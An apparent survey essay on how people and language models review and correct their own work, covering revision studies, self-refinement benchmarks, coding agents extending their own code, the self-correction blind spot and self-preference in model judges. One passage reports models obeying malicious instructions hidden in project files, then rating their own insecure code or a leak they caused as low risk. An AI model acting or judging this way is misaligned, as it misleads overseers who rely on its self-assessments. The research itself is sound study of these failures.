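When Sommers asked the students why they hadn't changed more, they said, in essence, that they knew "something larger was wrong" but didn't think moving words around would help. They had detected a structural flaw but could not locate or correct it. Someone who read only the revised essays would have concluded that the students hadn't noticed the flaw.

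The study has clear limits. Sommers counted the changes, but her article describes the pattern in words and quotations rather than giving frequencies, so readers can't calculate how large the difference was. She recorded what people changed, not which flaws their drafts contained, so an experienced writer could reorganize an essay twice and still leave its worst fault. The groups also differed in more than practice, since people who are bad at revising are less likely to become editors. Every participant also suggested revisions to a stranger's composition, but the article doesn't compare those suggestions with the changes they made to their own essays, which would have isolated the effect of authorship.

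### What outsiders catch

If people miss flaws in their plans because they share the plan's assumptions, an outsider should do better. A 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, cited by Blavier and colleagues, partly supports this. Observers detected mistakes (errors in the plan) more easily than slips (errors in carrying it out), whereas people checking their own work usually find slips more easily. Observers who were experts in the field and saw the error happen did better still.

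The reversal makes sense because a slip is a mismatch between what a person does and what they meant to do, and only that person knows what they meant. Someone who watches a colleague make tea can't know that the colleague meant to make coffee. But anyone who knows how to make coffee can see when a colleague is using a bad method.

This seems to contradict Shafto's results, in which outsiders caught far more spelling errors than errors of meaning. The results probably differ because the outsiders had different things to compare the work with. Every proofreader knows how to spell "greater", so a misspelling violates a public rule as well as the writer's private intention. Programs and reports are closer to Shafto's passages. The swapped date in the bank program contradicts written documentation that any reviewer can read, so an outsider has no special disadvantage in finding it. The human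 evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the gap between finding local errors and finding structural flaws is specific to self-review or common to all reviewing.

Outsiders also miss many errors. In Doireau's study, a third person detected only 30% of them. Incident reports are another reason for doubt. Alexander classified who had caught each error in 245 reports from airline crews. Where this was clear from the report, the person who made the error caught 14% of the slips, 26% of the lapses and 19% of the mistakes. Air traffic controllers caught more than half of each kind. The differences between the types of error were not statistically significant.

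This is weak evidence against the claim that people catch their own slips more readily than their mistakes, because a pilot who enters the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has nothing to report. Slips made up only a fifth of the errors in the sample, and Alexander suggests that pilots correct most slips before they create an unsafe situation. The reports would then contain mainly the slips that pilots missed, and we can't tell from them how many pilots caught. The controllers also had more than fresh eyes. They had issued the clearances that the crews were supposed to follow, so they knew what the aircraft should have been doing.

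People can miss their own small errors when nothing draws attention to them. In a 1962 hospital study that Alexander describes, an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, including omitted doses, wrong amounts and doses at the wrong time. The nurses noticed none of them. Most were failures to carry out a correct instruction, which should be easy to notice according to the mismatch argument. But when a patient got worse, staff could attribute it to the illness, so the results didn't expose the error.

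### Is it an inability?

People can find some bad plans in their own work without help. They found about half of their wrong methods in Allwood's experiment and most of their mistakes in Rizzo's, and experienced writers routinely reorganize their own arguments. How much trouble people have depends on the task. They have little when the work quickly produces visible results and more when it doesn't. Laboratory problems take minutes and often produce a number that looks wrong, whereas the consequences of a bad research plan may take months to appear. People may well be worse at finding flaws in their research plans than in their solutions to statistics problems, but none of these experiments measured that.

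Authors are probably better at catching their own design flaws than everyday experience suggests. When an author notices a bad plan early and replaces it, the finished work shows no trace of the flaw, so other people remember only the flaws that got through. In hindsight, those flaws also seem easier to spot than they were. Woods and Cook review experiments in which people who knew how an event had turned out overestimated what they would have known beforehand, even after being warned about this bias. In one study, anesthesiologists judged identical care more harshly when they learned that the patient had done badly.

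A person fixated on a plan may keep missing evidence that is in plain view. Woods and Cook observe that the solution seems obvious to the fixated person once someone points it out. If so, the person often had the knowledge to recognize the flaw but failed to apply it to a plan they had stopped questioning.

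## What models fix when they criticise and refine their own work

A model reviewing its own work in the same session usually just adds more text to the conversation, whereas a person stuck on a bad plan can sleep on it or ask a colleague. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much the added text improves the work, mostly on problems with one right answer.

### Draft, critique, revise, stop

A self-refinement loop goes through the three stages that Kamoi and colleagues describe (draft, critique and revision), then either stops or starts another round. The user may set the number of rounds in advance, let the model decide when to stop, or continue until the work passes a test. If the number is fixed, the model is asked for improvements even when the draft needs none.

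A round of self-review can therefore lower accuracy as well as raise it. Suppose a fraction *a* of the first answers is right, and the round corrects a fraction *c* of the wrong answers but makes a fraction *d* of the right ones wrong. Accuracy after the round is *a*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, so the round raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ad*.

A model that starts at 50% accuracy improves whenever the share of wrong answers it repairs (*c*) is larger than the share of right answers it spoils (*d*). A model that starts at 90% has nine right answers for every wrong one, so *c* has to be more than nine times *d*. If it repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 3% of its right ones, its accuracy falls from 90% to 89.3%. At the same rates, the weaker model would rise from 50% to 58.5%.

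### Early gains and doubts

In 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one model repeatedly drafts, criticizes and revises. They reported that a model's own feedback could improve its output. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Chain-of-Verification, another 2023 method, which replaces the open-ended critique with specific checking questions.

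Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues published *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. According to *The Calibration Floor* (2026), they found that models tended to get worse when asked to fix their own reasoning without outside feedback. Critics also pointed out that some earlier gains had depended on an answer key.

A 2024 survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no convincing cases of models correcting their own work using feedback they produced from a prompt alone, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as those where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. Correction did work when models had reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program, or after large-scale training to self-correct.

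### Models trained to reason at length

Many leading models now write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning that led to right answers more likely. These models often reach an answer and then go over the problem again before replying, so much of the criticism and revision happens before the user sees a first draft.

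Some researchers train models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes one such method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning over several turns. The same paper reports that a separate round of revision can still help a model that has already reasoned at length. Phi-4-reasoning's score rose from 74.0% to 78.3% on Corr2Cause, a set of questions about which causal claims follow from given correlations.

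*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models do after they reach a first answer to a mathematics problem. The researchers collected 3,427 solutions from each model across five datasets and had another model mark every line that stated a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct. The researchers counted everything after the first possible answer as reflection.

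In more than 90% of cases, the next candidate answer was the same answer again or another correct one. Reflection turned a wrong answer into a right one in less than 2% of cases for most models. It used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 90% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because a reviewer should confirm a right answer. A better measure is how many wrong first answers the model corrects. Kang and colleagues stopped one of the models, Qwen3-8B, at what a detector classified as its first answer. Its accuracy averaged 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when it ran to the end, so reflection removed about a fifth of its errors, after subtracting any it introduced.

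Training improved the models' first answers far more than their reflection. The researchers compared two pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. They also fine-tuned two small models on sets of solutions, varying the share that contained a successful correction from none to all. Regardless of the share, the models followed a wrong candidate answer with a right one around 4–6% of the time.

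But the method can't detect when a model abandons a bad approach before stating an answer. A change of plan is quite likely to happen at that stage, especially on hard problems, where the first candidate answer came later. So the results show that these models seldom overturn an answer once they have reached it, but not that they seldom change their plans.

### Where a second pass helps

Stav and colleagues had five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of Gemini Pro, answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. Revision brought clear gains on some tasks. The largest were on SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver assigns true or false to variables so that every clause in a formula holds. Revision removed 66% of SAT errors on average. Mistral Large's accuracy, for example, rose from 35% to 65%.

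Finding a solution to a SAT problem can be very hard, but checking one is easy, because a wrong assignment breaks at least one clause and the model can test each clause separately. The error is therefore local. Revision changed a right SAT answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of all cases.

On the other question sets, revision changed as many as 13% of all answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers and spoiled 13.25% on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, so its score fell slightly. In the word game Codenames, it replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse. Gains were larger on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65), although other models had judged how easy each subtask was to verify. Stav and colleagues didn't test long documents or programs.

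Older models did worse in Tang, Li and colleagues' *RealCritic* (2025), which scores a critique by whether the correction that follows it is right. Six models answered questions from eight datasets, then criticized and corrected their own answers. Five lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average. The sixth, an early reasoning model called o1-mini, gained 3.3 points.

Even that gain may not reflect better reviewing. On a set of college mathematics problems, o1-mini rose from 20% to 44%, but the other five models had scored 40–46% on their first attempt. Its first answers were oddly poor for such a capable model, the kind of weak starting point Kamoi and colleagues warn about. *The Calibration Floor* describes one way such a gain can arise. If a model runs out of tokens or states its answer in a form the scoring program can't read, the program marks the answer wrong. A second attempt that only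 fixes the format then looks like a correction.

Tang and colleagues also had the models criticize solutions that other models had written. On some tasks, critics turned 30–45% of all the solutions from wrong to right, whereas most models did this for fewer than 5% of their own. The experiment doesn't show that models are much better at criticizing others' work, because half of the other models' solutions were wrong by design. By contrast, GPT-4o had answered 95% of one set of school problems correctly by itself, so it had only 5% left to correct.

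GPT-4o also did worse on those school problems when it started from somebody else's solution, reaching the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 95% from scratch.

### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

In Li's experiment on detecting, locating and correcting errors, the most accurate of the three models corrected the smallest share of its own wrong answers, which Li calls the "accuracy-correction paradox". Li's explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem or reasoning badly, while weaker models make more calculation mistakes, which are easier to fix.

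| Model | Right first time | Wrong answers corrected | Errors labeled as calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) | 22% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) | 62% |

If this were true in general, self-review would get less useful as models improved. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, raises that possibility. But the evidence is very weak. With only 30 errors for DeepSeek, chance could easily explain its lower correction rate. The models also labeled their own errors, so a model that misunderstood a problem may have mislabeled the result. And the labels for DeepSeek can't cover all 30 errors, because no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22%.

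Claude 3 Haiku is a counterexample in the same table. Far fewer of its errors than GPT-3.5's were in calculation, yet it corrected a slightly larger share of its errors. Comparing correction rates for calculation errors and misreadings within each model would be the most direct test, but Li doesn't report those rates.

Stav and colleagues' results allow a rough check of Li's prediction on newer models. On the open-ended part of BBEH, Gemini Pro was by far the strongest model and corrected about 9% of its wrong answers, while the other four corrected 14–24%, as Li would predict. On the multiple-choice part, it corrected 25%, near the top of the range. On SAT, it corrected all of its errors, but it had made few. How easily a model can check its answer seems to matter at least as much as how strong the model is.

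Li also had each model name the faulty step before trying again. This lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 27% to 15% and Claude's from 29% to 13%, while DeepSeek went from 5 corrections to 8. Tyen and colleagues had found that models could correct mistakes when given the true location, whereas Li's models had to find the faulty step themselves. A critique that points to the wrong step can be worse than none, because the model then revises a step that was fine.

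### Planning errors in short problems

*Self-Correction Bench* separates execution errors from planning errors, much as Reason separated slips from mistakes. It adds a third kind, the problem-representation error, which is a misunderstanding of what the problem requires.

In a short problem, though, even a planning error can be local. Suppose a shop sells pens for €2 each and gives away every third pen, and a model is asked how much nine pens cost. If it answers €18, it has left the offer out of its plan. A reviewer can find the fault by comparing one sentence of the question with one line of the solution, and solving the problem again takes seconds. The reviewer doesn't have to keep a long piece of work in mind or search many pages for something missing.

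Poor self-correction on such problems therefore doesn't show that models are especially bad at finding structural errors. They may be bad at reviewing in general, or their remaining errors may be hard for any reviewer to find. Models that do correct themselves may have solved the problem again, as Li's models probably did, so their success doesn't show that they could find a bad plan in a large program.

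Lists of failures are also easy to misread. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) classifies failed self-corrections on science and mathematics questions and attributes 33% to logical oversights, 22% to factual errors and only 4% to faulty computation. As with Allwood and Montgomery's statistics problems, these shares can't show whether models fix arithmetic more reliably than reasoning unless we also know how common each kind of error was to begin with. The logical oversights also include faults in a single step, such as the paper's example of a misapplied formula.

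Better evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player must work out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) records errors that people and models made on it. People corrected 134 of 136 slips in which they entered a move they did not intend, and 11 of 15 wrong beliefs about how a game worked. Fifteen is a small sample, but the difference is in the direction that the human research would predict.

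Models corrected 451 of 593 wrong beliefs about the rules (76%) and recovered from 728 of 822 failed attempts to reach a goal (89%). They made only seven slips, of which they corrected six, too few for a useful comparison. These counts come only from games that the models won, and a model that never gave up a wrong belief would probably have lost. Still, models can revise a mistaken assumption when the game keeps producing results that contradict it, much as people did in Rizzo's database searches.

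Recent models can also reconsider an assumption in a written exercise. In *SIRIS* (2026), thirteen models judged whether research recommendations still held when the simulation behind them contained errors, then reviewed their own judgments. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 but introduced 15, for a gain of 1 point.

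GPT-6 Astra improved mainly by restoring sound recommendations it had rejected, so it was too critical at first. The test is one of the few to examine self-review of assumptions rather than steps, and it includes recent models. But deciding whether to keep a given recommendation is a much narrower task than searching a whole project for an assumption nobody has questioned.

### When agents extend their own code

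Programs that grow in stages leave more room for structural flaws. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs and then extend them as new requirements arrived, across 36 problems with 196 stages in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files, then has to extend it to handle other programming languages and more complex patterns. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the first version will have to rewrite much of it.

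The agent starts each stage in a new session with the existing code but not the earlier conversation, and nobody asks it to review the design. The benchmark therefore shows whether agents repair their designs unprompted, not how well they would review them if asked.

The researchers tracked erosion, their term for how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions. They weight each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. For example, suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function weighs 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each, or 200 together, so erosion is 50%.

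Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human-written Python projects. Agents tended to add each new case to an existing function instead of reorganizing the code. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical branches for seven different options.

Instructions to avoid common kinds of bad code lowered average erosion by 34% to 58% in three models, but in most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage. *Software Engineering*, a results page from Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists an erosion score of 0.56 for GPT-6 Astra at its highest listed effort setting. The model passed every test at 16% of the stages. GPT-5.5, the best model in the original study, did so at 15% and had an erosion score of 0.49, so newer models haven't solved the problem.

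Erosion, however, is closer to Mäntylä and Lassenius's evolvability defects and is not the same as a structural flaw. A simple program can find an overgrown function without knowing what the software is for. Erosion matters for the claim about self-review only if it tends to occur alongside plans that fail.

Two studies tested this by having agents build on earlier code, and reached different conclusions. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only rewrites that passed the existing tests, then gave an agent a further task on either the rewritten code or the human original. Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13 points. The average loss was 8 points on tasks that involved reorganizing code and 4 on bug fixes.

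In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents make three changes in a row to real projects. They ran each later change twice, once from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. But the gap disappeared when that work passed all the earlier tests and hadn't already solved the next task. This suggests that the agents' designs were no harder to build on than the developers' and that the gap came from faults already in the code.

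The studies may disagree less than they seem to. Patel and colleagues found that standard complexity measures mostly didn't explain the losses. The clearest signs of trouble were differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors. Existing tests can easily miss such differences, so in both studies the code's wrong behavior may have hindered the later agent more than its poor organization did.

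Agents in Pan and colleagues' study also rarely repaired old faults unasked. In two-thirds of cases where an agent built on its own work, the code already failed some earlier tests. Only 1.9% of the changes to such code ended with every test passing. In one project, an agent split its input incorrectly in the first task and then reused the faulty logic in the second. The agents couldn't see these tests and nobody had asked them to look for old errors, so the 1.9% figure doesn't measure what self-review would have found.

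### Asking again and again

A user who suspects that the design is bad might repeatedly ask the agent to improve it. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and 60 Java programs. In a single session, a simulated user asked ten times for further refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, but never specified what to change.

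The first pass brought most of the improvement. After that, measures of complexity and untidiness stopped falling, while coupling (how much a program's parts depend on one another) kept rising. The agents mostly added structure. On ten student programs, GPT-5.5 split code off into new functions or classes about 23 times per program but merged pieces only 0.1 times. On 50 smaller programs, GPT-5.4 deleted an average of 13 elements that it had added earlier.

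Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to make changes after about three requests on the smaller programs, sooner than any other model. But it often made changes when the user asked again. On the student programs, it edited the code in 72% of the replies where it appeared to say no change was necessary. This figure is rough because the keyword search used to identify those replies was wrong about a quarter of the time.

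The programs were clean to begin with, so the experiment measures when agents stop editing and can't show how many design flaws they would find. It suggests that further edits are poor evidence of further problems. A user who sees the agent still making changes in the fifth round may think the review is finding deeper faults, when the agent is only doing what the user asked.

In real projects, too, agents seem to concentrate on small repairs. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) compares why agents and people refactor code. Removing duplicated code was the reason for 1.1% of agents' refactoring and 13.7% of people's, and making code reusable accounted for 4.6% and 12.9%. Sommers's students similarly replaced repeated words but left repeated ideas alone. However, people may give agents smaller jobs, which would explain part of the difference.

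Agents can make broader changes when they are told where to look. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave four recent models an automatic report after each change. The report listed any function the model had just edited that had more than six independent paths through it. A control group received the same general instructions without the measurements. On SlopCodeBench problems, final erosion ranged from 5% to 70% in the control group, depending on the model, and fell below 1% with the reports. The agents could therefore reorganize their code, but mostly didn't without the measurements.

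Much of the improvement came from splitting long functions into shorter ones. When the researchers merged functions that were used only once back into the code they came from, only 8–18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the models. Correctness on hidden tests didn't detectably improve. Chapados and colleagues suggest this is partly because many failures come from misread requirements or overlooked cases in code that is already simple. The duplicate rule in the bank program is a fault of this kind. It has hardly any branches, so a complexity report would give the agent no reason to look at it.

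## Whether a model treats its own errors differently

A reviewer can miss an error because it doesn't know enough to recognize it, or because it knows enough but doesn't use that knowledge. Coding agents that reorganize their programs only when a report points to the problem resemble the second case, since they are able to reorganize a program but don't do so without such a report.

Suppose a model has written the bank program with the duplicate rule. If nothing in its training suggests that two customers might pay the same amount on the same day, it won't object to the rule in anyone's program, and finding the error will take a more capable reviewer or more information. But if it would object to the rule in a user's program and not in its own, it has the knowledge and fails to apply it, so presenting the work differently may be enough.

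### The same error in two places

Markers in a conversation's context show whether each turn belongs to the user or the model, so an experimenter can write words into the model's turn that the model never generated. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Ken Tsui uses this to present the same question and error, worded identically, in two conditions. In one, the error is in the model's turn, and the model continues writing from there. In the other, the error is in the user's message, and the model replies to it. If the model reaches the right answer only when the error is in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain its failure in the other condition.

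For example, in Tsui's illustration, the question is what 1 + 1 is and the planted answer is 3. The model explained that the sum is 2 when the user gave the wrong answer, but ended its reply without a correction when the error was in its own turn.

Tsui calls this difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn ÷ share corrected in the user's message).

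On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, corrected 1.9% of errors in its own turn and 65.2% of the same errors in the user's message. This gives it a blind spot score of 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652 = 0.971, or 97.1%. A score of zero means the position of the errors makes no difference, and a negative score means the model corrects a larger share of the errors when they are in its own turn.

Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even when a model lacks the knowledge to correct most errors. On a harder dataset, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 2.0% of errors in its own turn and 18.1% in the user's message. That is a blind spot of 89%, but the model also failed to correct 81.9% of the errors in the user's message.

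The benchmark has three datasets:

- SCLI5 has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as C for the letter that comes after A.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems. Another model, GPT-4.1, inserted one mistake into each worked solution and carried it through to a wrong answer.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model really made. One asks how many ways a committee can sit around a table if members of each party stay together. The solution counts 60 ways to order five Democrats instead of 120, does the same for five Republicans, and arrives at 7,200 seatings instead of 28,800.

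Tsui tested 14 open-source models that answer without a long chain of reasoning and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. The table gives the average share of errors the models corrected in each condition, including a third in which Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

| Dataset | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
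| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Four of the models had a similar average blind spot (62.8%) on puzzles about logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects. Experimenters can't write text into the model's turn with most commercial models, but they could with two older ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, which had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

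The two conditions differ in where the error appears in the conversation as well as in who seems to have made it. A user's message always calls for a new reply, but a model's turn that ends with "The answer is 3" already looks complete, so the model will most likely stop there. Tsui acknowledges that role and position change together, and limits the claim to "conversational role" rather than authorship.

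Self-review falls between the two conditions. The error is in the model's turn, but the user then asks for a check and the model starts a new turn. Nobody in Tsui's experiment asked for a check, so the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how many errors self-review would miss.

### Why one word helps

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. A reply can hardly end on that word, and in training text a second thought usually follows it. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. So the models had the knowledge to correct most of these planted errors but weren't using it.

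Tsui traces the problem to training data. People usually leave their false starts out of what they publish. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other.

To test this explanation, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those reasoning datasets, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. On GSM8K-SC, the trained model corrected 36.3% of errors in its own turn, up from 1.9%. But its correction rate for the user's errors fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, and that drop also shrinks the measured blind spot. If that rate had stayed the same, the remaining blind spot would have been 44% instead of 35%.

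Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some scored below zero. Qwen3-14B can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. It corrected an average of 12% of the errors in its own turn without reasoning and 84% with it. Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% average probably overstates the problem for them.

Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations. Tsui recorded them at the last token of each error, with the error either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and calculated the average difference between the two conditions. This difference is a direction in the space of possible activations that reflects where the error appeared.

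When Llama-3.1-8B continued from an error in its own turn, subtracting that direction moved its activations toward what they would have been if the error had been in the user's message. The model then corrected 25.8% of the GSM8K-SC errors, compared with 1.9% before. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The conversational role therefore influences correction, at least in these two models, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because the model still corrected far fewer errors than when they were in the user's message. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work in some other way.

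### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a theory of why the blind spot occurs. The theory treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. A matrix describes how a disturbance carries over from each generation step to the next, and multiplying these matrices together gives one matrix for the whole passage.

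The theory depends on that matrix's spectral radius, ρ, which is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It determines whether a disturbance grows or dies out when the matrix is applied repeatedly. After ten applications, a disturbance shrinks to about 11% of its original size if ρ = 0.8 and grows about sixfold if ρ = 1.2. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. The error then keeps growing and pulls the model's later predictions into agreement with it.

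The theory assumes that the internal state changes smoothly, that no single step can magnify a disturbance without limit, and that one eigenvalue dominates. It also assumes that a model's own error enters as a disturbance of its internal state, while a user's error enters as fixed text, so it assumes much of the difference it is meant to explain. In Tsui's experiment, both errors are fixed text and only the role differs.

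Its account of "Wait" has further problems. Under the theory, a word triggers correction if its effect on the internal state, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu put the effect of "Wait" at 0.243 and compare it with the threshold for ρ = 0.95, which is 0.026. But the theory predicts no blind spot at ρ = 0.95 for "Wait" to remove, and they call the threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more. Their proof also derives that the effect must be below the threshold, but then concludes that it must be above it.

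They do report ρ above 1 for two conventionally trained language models with large blind spots, and below 1 for two reasoning models with small ones. The two pairs also differ in their training, which Tsui's simpler explanation already covers.

### Errors the model really made

Results for natural errors were very different from those for planted ones. Tsui showed each of three small models, in a user's message, mistakes it had made and left uncorrected. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the problem set.

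If a hundred natural errors were moved into the user's message, the models would therefore correct between four and eleven of them. Tsui calls this range a lower bound on the share of errors the models knew enough to catch, since they might have caught more if the errors had been presented differently. Even so, these results don't show that the apparent author matters for the other ninety or so. The models may not have known enough to correct them.

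Llama-3.1-8B corrected 65.2% of the planted GSM8K-SC errors when they were in the user's message, but only 9.9% of its own errors on a collection of mathematics problems. Some of those problems came from competitions, but excluding the two hardest sources raised the second figure only to 12.4%. A likely reason is that the model reviewed its answers with the same weights that had produced the mistakes. Reasoning models may have the same difficulty. They readily correct planted errors, but Kang and colleagues found that they rarely overturn their own answers.

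Even the small gain on natural errors may come from giving the models another chance to answer rather than from the change of role. Some errors might have disappeared if the user had just asked for a check in the same conversation, which Tsui's experiment did not test.

The benchmark covers arithmetic, logic and facts, not the design of a large piece of work. GSM8K-SC includes planted errors in planning and in understanding the problem, but Tsui doesn't report their correction rates separately from those for calculation errors. The blind spot result therefore can't show whether models overlook structural flaws more often than local errors.

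### Leniency toward earlier turns

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary self-review by asking models to rate their own work. Ten models wrote code or took actions such as sending emails, then rated how correct or risky the result was. The work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, in the model's previous turn, or in the same turn as the rating.

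In one test, GPT-5 rated code changes it had written to fix problems in real software projects, and the projects' tests showed which changes worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when the code was in a user's message, 0.92 when it was in GPT-5's own previous turn and 0.89 when it was in the same turn as the rating.

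The model's ratings rose mainly for code that failed the tests, where leniency does the most harm. In another test, models followed malicious instructions hidden in the project's files and wrote code with security holes. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such code when it appeared as the model's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself.

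The layout of the conversation can't fully explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the same layouts, presented as its own, it scored 0.99 every time. The effect was strongest when a model judged work it had actually produced. Telling a model that it or another model had written the code usually changed the average rating by no more than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the leniency.

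The weaker effect on other models' work casts doubt on tests that use planted errors, because a model may respond differently to words that an experimenter has put in its turn. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stray formatting tags left by testing software changed how often models claimed a turn as their own. Some models were also more likely to claim successful work than failed work.

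Khullar and colleagues used short tasks, so their results can't show how leniency develops over a long project. Rating code is also easier than reviewing it, since a model can give bad code a low score without identifying what is wrong. This may be why GPT-5 separated its good and bad code so well while Tsui's much smaller models corrected so few of their own errors. The ratings also don't show whether code failed a test because of a typing error or a misconceived plan.

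A model's earlier replies can also mislead it even when it isn't lenient toward its own work. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a model that wrongly listed *The Bell Jar* among novels with child narrators and then copied the list into its next draft. The mistake didn't recur when the researchers removed the model's earlier replies from the context.

### Do models prefer their own text?

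Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own text when judging several answers. A 2024 study by Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could recognize its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training that made models better at recognizing their own text also increased their preference for it. If models favor text they recognize as their own, self-review will tend to be too generous.

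A model that prefers its own answer may be right, because strong models often write the better one. Later researchers therefore counted a model's vote for its own answer only when that answer was wrong or worse than the alternative. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this isn't enough. A model that can't answer a question will probably also struggle to judge answers to it, and may vote for a wrong answer regardless of which model wrote it.

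Researchers compared how readily a model voted for its own wrong answers with how readily it voted for other models' wrong answers to the same questions. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

The other results varied widely. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of winning, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers about 5 points less than it gave other models'. GPT-4 gave its own inferior news summaries 18 to 23 points less than it gave other models' inferior summaries, although Panickssery and colleagues had found self-preference in summaries.

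Some models consistently favor other models' work over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had 20 models choose between pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal. They compared how often each model chose its own answers with a baseline from its choices between other models' answers. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored others', and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, compared with 42%. These figures depend on the two scoring models being right that the answers were nearly equal.

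Models may not recognize their own code. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) showed five commercial models one Python solution at a time and asked each whether it had written the code. Adjusted for how readily each model answered yes, accuracy was 49% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to pick the longer one. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 84% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, which usually wrote shorter solutions, but only 32% of the time against GPT-5, which usually wrote longer ones. Claude Haiku also preferred its own solutions when judging quality, but probably because of their style, since the preference disappeared once the researchers removed comments and other explanatory notes and gave the variables neutral names.

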